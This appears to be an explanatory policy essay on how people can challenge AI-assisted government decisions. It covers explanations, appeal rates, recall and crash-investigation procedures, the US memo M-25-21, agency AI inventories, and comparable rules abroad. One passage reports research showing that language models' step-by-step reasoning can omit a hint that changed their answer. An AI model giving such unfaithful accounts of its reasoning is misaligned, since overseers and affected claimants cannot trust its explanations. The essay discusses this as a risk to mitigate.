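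The usefulness of a right to an explanation depends on the kind of explanation. For example, a claimant who earns $700 twice a month, or $1,400, should qualify for a benefit for people who earn at most $1,500 a month. But if the software treats the pay as fortnightly, it counts 26 payments a year instead of 24, calculates a monthly income of $1,517, and refuses the claim.

| Explanation | What the letter might contain | Can the claimant find the mistake? |
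|---|---|---|
| Rule and facts applied | The limit is $1,500. We counted 26 payments of $700 a year, or $1,517 a month. | Yes, by showing that there are 24 payments |
| Most influential factors | Income 60%, time in current job 25%, household size 15% | No, because there is no figure to check |
| What would have changed the result | You would have qualified with $17 a month less income. | Only partly, because it shows that income matters but not how the agency counted it |

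To appeal, a claimant needs to know the rule and the facts behind the decision. The claimant can then work out which document to send, and a lawyer can check whether the rule is lawful. In Robodebt, a letter that explained the income averaging would have revealed the unlawful method to everyone who received it.

A list of influential factors is more useful to someone auditing the model than to someone appealing a decision. Different methods of measuring influence can rank the factors differently for the same result, and an influential factor is not necessarily wrong. Idaho's first replacement letter came with the full calculation, which is better than such a list, but participants still could not see what had changed.

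Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2017 for the third kind of explanation, counterfactuals, partly because an organisation can provide them without revealing how its model works. Counterfactuals can help someone decide what to do next. A person refused credit, for example, may learn that paying off one card would be enough. They could also expose discrimination by showing that changing only a claimant's age would have removed a flag. But if a benefit was miscalculated, a claimant who learns that they would have qualified with $17 less income may cut their hours when they only needed the calculation corrected.

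If an agency bases a decision only on a risk score, it may have no rule and facts to report. It can explain that the claimant resembles people whose claims were wrong, but the claimant has no way to rebut that. This is a strong reason to use scores only to choose which cases to check, and to base any refusal on what the check finds.

Language models can write a convincing explanation of the right kind that had nothing to do with the result. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' step-by-step reasoning could leave out a hint in the question that had changed their answers. An agency can reduce this risk by having a fixed-rule system apply the rule and using the language model only to put the result into plain words. Checking the letter against the calculation will then reveal any wrong figure.

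### Few people appeal, and many of them win

People with good reasons to appeal often do not. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, examined requests for advance approval of treatment in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare run by private insurers. In 2023 the insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

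The successful appeals made up only 9.6% of all refusals, so they do not establish that about four refusals in five were wrong. The error rate was at most 9.6% if every unchallenged refusal was correct, and about 98% if all of them were wrong. The appeals alone cannot show where the true rate lies in that range.

Appealed cases, like Michigan's fraud findings, are not a fair sample. Some people win by supplying a document that the first decision-maker never had, perhaps because the agency did not ask for it properly or the applicant forgot it. A judge may also see a borderline case differently. Appeals almost never reveal mistakes in the claimant's favour, because people who get too much have no reason to appeal.

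In Idaho, similarly, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, while the state estimated that 10% to 15% of all budgets were too low. Both figures can be right if most of the people who asked for reconsideration had inadequate budgets. In *Mathews*, the two sides quoted reversal rates of 58.6% and 3.3% for the same disability system, because one counted only appealed decisions and the other counted all decisions. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a procedure.

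A low appeal rate may mean that people accept the decision, or that they are too ill or confused to contest it. An Idaho service coordinator described spending hours gathering documents and finding witnesses before hearings that took two to four hours. None of her clients could have done this alone, and most could not read the notice.

Agencies should still study the appeals they lose. Twenty reversals for the same reason are good evidence of a faulty rule, even though they do not show how many other people it affects.

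### What can a firm do about a recall?

A manufacturer has far more procedural protection than a benefit claimant. If a firm refuses to recall a product, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally bring a formal case before an administrative judge. Its staff have to prove the hazard, and the firm can present its own experts and question the agency's. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, and the firm can then go to court. The agency began such a case against Amazon in July 2021 over products that other companies had sold through its site, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. The commissioners issued their final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued two months later.

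Public warnings are quicker, but before the agency publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it must usually send the firm a summary, allow 15 days for comments and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. It can shorten this period when public safety requires it. The firm is well placed to notice if a model has attributed another company's heaters to it. But consumer groups have long complained that the rule keeps people from learning about dangerous products in time.

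Before the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders a vehicle recall, it must publish an initial decision and let the manufacturer respond, including at a public meeting. If the manufacturer still refuses, the agency has to prove the defect in court. In September 2023 it made an initial decision that about 52 million airbag inflators designed by ARC Automotive were defective. Seven had ruptured in the United States, or about one in 7.4 million. Such a case depends on whether the ruptures have a common cause that threatens the other inflators, which can't be determined by counting complaints. A model might flag a possible defect and prompt an investigation, but engineers would still have to supply the proof.

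Drivers have much weaker rights. Anyone can petition the agency to investigate a defect, and it has to answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. But in 1988 a federal appeals court held that judges cannot review such a refusal. If an AI system causes the agency to overlook a real defect, owners can complain, petition again or sue the manufacturer, but they cannot force the agency to investigate.

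### Can anyone challenge a probable cause?

Firms that take part in an accident investigation can send the National Transportation Safety Board their own proposed findings before it decides. Afterwards, they and others with a direct interest can petition the board to reconsider, but they must present new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. The board itself rules on these petitions.

There is almost no way to challenge the National Transportation Safety Board's accident findings in court. In 2006 a small plane crashed near Bloomington, Indiana, killing the pilot, Georgina Joshi, and her four passengers. The board blamed her for descending too low on the approach. Her father, Yatish Joshi, hired experts who argued that she might have been avoiding another aircraft. He petitioned the board to change its findings, but it refused. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the federal appeals court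 in Washington dismissed his case without deciding whether the board was right. It held that neither the report nor the refusal was an order that courts could review, because neither had legal consequences for him.

That conclusion relies partly on a law that keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A family cannot use the board's finding of probable cause to prove that an airline was negligent, and the airline cannot use it to blame the pilot. This protects the board's independence and lets a jury reach its own view. But a mistaken finding can still harm a dead pilot's reputation, and regulators and manufacturers may act on it.

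The ban covers the board's conclusions but not the separate factual reports that its investigators write. Lawyers can show these reports to a jury and question investigators about the facts, though not about their opinions. An AI error could therefore do more legal damage in an interview transcript or a summary of maintenance records than in the board's finding of probable cause. Opposing experts might catch such an error, but only if they can compare the report with the original evidence.

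## What must agencies check, and who answers for failures?

An appeal helps only the person who brings it, and only after the decision. Governments have therefore begun to require agencies to check AI systems before and during use, whether or not anyone complains. The main rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21. The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI, and each agency decides which of its systems qualify.

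### When is AI high-impact?

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government services, and human health and safety. An agency therefore has to assess how the decision affects those interests and how much it depends on the AI's output.

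OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for certain decisions, including granting benefits, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud against government services and allocating care under public health insurance. An agency can still conclude that a tool used for one of these purposes is not high-impact, but an official must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

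The rules also apply to AI that contractors use on an agency's behalf, but they exclude software that only follows human-written rules. Robodebt and MiDAS would therefore have been exempt even if a US federal agency had run them. The rules do not bind states, so they do not directly govern the tools Michigan and Nevada use to check food-assistance cases.

### The seven minimum practices

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for each high-impact system or safely stop using it.

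| Practice | What the agency must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results expected in real conditions and plan for the risks | No required accuracy |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, costs, data quality and effects on rights, and compare the tool with the existing process | The reviewer works for the same agency |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically for harm or changes in performance | Only "where feasible" |
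| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and manage its risks | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, and a fail-safe against significant harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Review and appeal | Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal | Only "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they submit | Only "where appropriate" |

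The impact assessment is the most useful of these checks because the agency must compare the tool with existing practice, and the person who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. Someone who did not help develop the tool must review it, and the person who signs must see the reviewer's comments. The agency does not have to publish the assessment. It must have a plan to suspend a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but it sets that level itself.

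M-25-21 also does not require agencies to tell people when AI played a part in a decision. The previous administration's rules required agencies to record in their public inventories whether they notified people affected by the riskiest systems and let them opt out (Langevin, 2025, *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*).

There are two formal exceptions. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though people should be able to opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

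### Applying the test to three tools

A model that refuses benefit claims by itself is easy to classify as high-impact, because OMB presumes that it is and no official has given a separate reason for the refusal. If the model only drafts the refusal, whether the use is high-impact depends on what the official reads before signing.

A model that ranks product complaints is harder to classify, because OMB's list does not mention recalls of household goods or vehicles, but its general definition of high-impact AI covers human safety. Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive in a week and staff read the 200 that the model ranks highest. An official who opens a case on one of those can justify it from the complaint itself. For the other 800, the model's ranking is the only reason the agency did nothing. M-25-21 counts AI that "silently declines to take an action" among the sources of risk, so the better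 reading is that this ranking is high-impact. Unless staff eventually read every complaint, an agency can't defend the ranking by saying that it only sets the reading order.

A model that summarises accident evidence is the least likely to qualify under OMB's test. The safety board's findings are not binding, and investigators who read the original logs and interviews can determine a probable cause without relying on the summary. But an investigator facing thousands of pages might read only the summary, and a wrong finding can leave a hazard in service. The extra criteria in the NTSB plan suit this situation better because they require reviewers to consider whether a tool could influence a conclusion, even if it is not a principal basis for one.

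### Does calling a tool advisory take it outside the rules?

The fullest official guidance comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) concludes that AI can screen résumés, summarise candidates and propose rejecting some of them, typically without being high-impact. OPM reasons that the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision, because an official who independently reviews the record supplies the justification.

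When AI screens job applicants, OPM lets an agency treat the tool as not high-impact only if officials review the documents as well as the summary and the agency checks accuracy by sampling. If officials merely approve the output, the tool is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. The guidance covers only hiring, but the same definition of high-impact applies to benefit tools, so a benefits agency could argue on the same grounds that its tool is not high-impact.

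Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he points out that summaries and recommendations will probably strongly influence who gets a job, yet the tool that produces them can be exempt from the safeguards.

The wording of M-25-21 supports him. It refers to "a" principal basis, which implies that a decision can have more than one, so the AI summary may still be one even if the official's own review is another. The Los Angeles experiment described earlier also supports him, because a chatbot's wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on easy questions that most could answer unaided.

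The test is also partly circular. To know whether its officials review a tool's output independently, an agency needs evidence such as how often they correct planted errors. But M-25-21 requires testing and monitoring only for tools already classed as high-impact, so an agency that classes a tool as advisory does not have to collect the evidence that might show the classification is wrong.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Medicare agency, classed two of its nearly 450 AI uses for 2025 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Differences in the departments' work may explain some of the gap, but HHS runs health insurance and child welfare programmes.

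How the department describes a tool can affect whether it is classed as high-impact. Its refugee office receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children who have left its care. In the 2024 inventory, a tool to sort the backlog would recommend which reports to read first, and the department classed it as safety-impacting, a forerunner of today's high-impact category. A very similar entry for 2025 describes extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but doesn't mention priorities, and the department determined that this version was not high-impact. That could be correct if the tool no longer affects the order in which staff read the reports, but outsiders cannot tell from the two-sentence explanation the department published.

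The department's 2025 inventory has two high-impact entries. It doesn't list WISeR, the Medicare programme in which contractors use AI to screen requests for treatment, as high-impact, although OMB's list of high-impact uses includes the allocation of care under public insurance. Timing might explain the omission, since WISeR began on 1 January 2026.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies' compliance in April 2026. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact systems in use and had withdrawn four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short, though it listed only one high-impact system, a tool that removes personal information.

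NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact system. The State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for its two high-impact systems, and the Environmental Protection Agency's one such system in use had not met all the requirements. Under M-25-21, agencies should have stopped using noncompliant systems unless a waiver covered the unmet requirement.

Some agencies complied by reclassifying tools. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot products out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be right, because an office assistant is not obviously a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

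The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. The Transportation Department includes the agency that handles vehicle recalls. These departments may still have done the checks. Almost all the evidence comes from agencies' own statements, and a completed inventory field does not show that a test was done well.

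Later directives have added to M-25-21 without replacing it. A December 2025 memo requires vendors to give agencies documents on how they trained their models, evaluation scores for accuracy and bias, and a way for users to send feedback, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. General evaluation scores would not show how often a model misreads a payslip, so a benefits agency still needs its own tests. In September 2026 an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it did not change the legal definitions, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*.

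### What auditors found in the inventories

Agencies began listing their AI uses under an executive order from President Trump's first term, and Congress later required the lists by law. The lists can reveal systems that nobody outside the agencies would otherwise know about. Langevin cites a Veterans Affairs model used to detect fraudulent changes to bank details. A veteran who switches banks could lose a month's payment because of a false positive and never learn that a model had caused it.

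The lists have been unreliable, though. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of 20 agencies gave comprehensive information on every AI use. The other 15 had missing or wrong data, and two lists included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

More recent audits found similar problems. GAO (2026) reported in March that the IRS, the tax agency, had an incomplete inventory and, after staff cuts, too few skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the tool would help the agency. GAO also found that the inventory left out several contracted AI tools that officials said helped build criminal cases. Omitting these tools is more serious than leaving a field blank, because a wrong lead in a criminal case can do severe harm.

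The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that May, criticised the inconsistent reporting.

Even a complete list may leave out the information that matters most to claimants. HealthLeaders reports that the HHS data lack answers to questions about monitoring for harm, appeals or public feedback.

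### How Canada, the UK and the EU compare

| Rules | What brings a system under them | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | An inventory entry, plus summaries of waivers and of decisions that a presumed use is not high-impact |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Software makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one | The completed impact assessment |
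| UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or deals with the public directly | A record of the tool's purpose, data, oversight and risks |
| EU: AI Act | The use is on the Act's high-risk list | An entry in an EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration |

Canada's test closes two of the gaps in M-25-21 by covering fixed-rule systems and tools that only assist an official. Before using a system, a department answers roughly 100 questions about the system's risks and safeguards. The risk answers produce a percentage score, which sets the system's impact level from I to IV. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

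Good safeguards can lower the level. If a department gets at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. A benefit system that scores 55% would start at level III, which begins just above 50%, but drop to level II after the deduction. A person would then no longer have to make the final decision. Because the department answers the questions itself, it has a reason to rate its safeguards generously.

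Outsiders can object to the answers only if departments publish them. In 2024 Canadian researchers listed about 300 automated tools in government, while the public portal held fewer than 20 assessments. The gap is large, although the two numbers are not directly comparable because many of the tools did not make decisions about people or were older than the directive.

The UK made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. It has grown since, but readers cannot tell from the number of records how many tools are missing. The register requires only disclosure, so a department could accurately describe a tool it had never tested for bias.

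The AI Act will require more of public bodies. Before using a high-risk benefit system, they must assess who could be harmed, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, then report the results to a regulator. A listed system can be exempt from these rules if it performs only a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. An agency therefore probably couldn't avoid the rules by calling a claimant's fraud score merely advisory. Systems that handle product complaints and accident reports are not on the list. The rules for listed systems have been postponed to December 2027, so compliance can't be measured yet. Each country may decide to what extent it fines its own public authorities.

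### Should the public comment first?

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that federal and state agencies should publish impact assessments and invite comments. They note that inventory entries are often a single sentence and that the public rarely has a say. They consider France's 2016 law arguably the best model. It opens the algorithms behind automated administrative decisions to records requests, and requires the government to notify the people affected and let them appeal to a person. Sanders and Schneier also praise Canada's assessments, but would require agencies to hold a comment period and respond to the substance of the comments before using AI for sensitive work.

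The proposal would probably have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who had done seasonal work could have spotted the flaw in a plain description of income averaging. Commenters cannot work out a model's error rate from a description, so the agency should publish test results at the same time.

Consultation takes time, and fraud investigators have good reason to keep exact cut-offs secret. An agency could limit the delay by consulting only on sensitive systems. But if agencies used OMB's high-impact category to identify those systems, HHS would have had to consult on just two of its AI uses for 2025. A criterion that is harder to avoid by reclassifying a system would work better, such as whether it processes individual benefit claims.

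### Minister, agency, official and contractor

A minister, or a department head in the United States, chooses the policy and answers to elected representatives for it. The agency is legally responsible for each decision and usually pays when a court finds one unlawful. Officials answer for their own conduct, and contractors mainly for what their contracts require. In Australia, taxpayers paid for the Robodebt settlements, and the anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct but made no such finding against any minister.

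To prevent this kind of diffusion, M-25-21 requires an identifiable person to accept the risk of each high-impact system. It also encourages agencies to assign this responsibility to officials at the "lowest appropriate level". These officials know the work best and can see when a tool goes wrong. But a programme manager may not feel free to refuse to sign for a system that the department's leaders have already promised to Congress. A fair rule would let the official stop the system and require any superior who restarted it to sign as well.

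M-25-21 creates no rights for people outside government, so the public cannot enforce its requirements directly. A claimant must rely on the constitutional and administrative law described earlier, and usually sues the agency rather than the company that built the tool.

Suppose a contractor's model misreads a payslip and an official refuses the claim. The contractor can blame the agency's poor scan, the agency can blame the official who signed, and the official can blame the model's summary. To work out who is at fault, an investigator needs the original scan, the version of the model, its output, and a log of what the official opened and wrote. Under M-25-21, agencies have to make monitoring traceable only "where possible". The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but that could be too short for an appeal. US disability hearings take 266 days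 on average, so logs kept for only six months would be deleted almost three months before a typical case finished.

Contracts can keep evidence secret. In a 2019 case about food-assistance sales at individual shops, the US Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold business information from the public. A business that normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government in confidence no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

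However, secrecy does not always protect the agency. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, the company that now supplies Nevada's food-assistance tool. The teachers could not check their scores, and in 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim proceed. He reasoned that if secrecy prevents a fair hearing, the remedy is to stop the district from using the scores while letting the company keep its secrets. Agencies can avoid this conflict if, before signing a contract, they secure the right to disclose test results and individual calculations.

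### What independent checking requires

Brien Lorenze signed the CPSC strategy as both executive director and chief AI officer. The executive director runs and modernises the agency, while the chief AI officer's duties include overseeing whether its AI is safe to use. M-25-21 allows agencies to appoint an existing official as chief AI officer, and there is no evidence that Lorenze misused the position. But an employee who found a serious fault in a complaint-sorting model would have had to report it to the person who had promoted the technology and managed the staff.

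Under M-25-21, even a chief AI officer with no other job is expected to both promote AI and oversee compliance. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". Someone who promotes a system may know it best and have an interest in making it work, but should not be the only person who can declare it safe.

The product-safety agency has an AI governance board that reviews proposed uses, but the agency's strategy does not list the board's members. The transportation board is clearer about who is involved. Its chief AI officer prepared its plan, its managing director issued it, and its general counsel and chief information security officer sit on the body that must approve each system. This spreads the decision more widely, but all these people work for the same agency.

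An independent reviewer needs a different boss from the people who run the system, access to real cases, enough skill to test the system, and the power to publish the findings or stop its use. Inspectors general come closest to meeting these requirements, as the Veterans Affairs audit of blood-pressure claims showed. But their independence has limits. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including those at Veterans Affairs, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

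A small agency could get some of this independence cheaply by exchanging reviewers with another agency. Vehicle-safety staff could read a random sample of the complaints that the product-safety agency's model ranked lowest, and publish how many described a serious hazard. Product-safety staff could do the same for vehicle complaints. Both groups know how to assess complaints, and neither would be judging its own managers' project.
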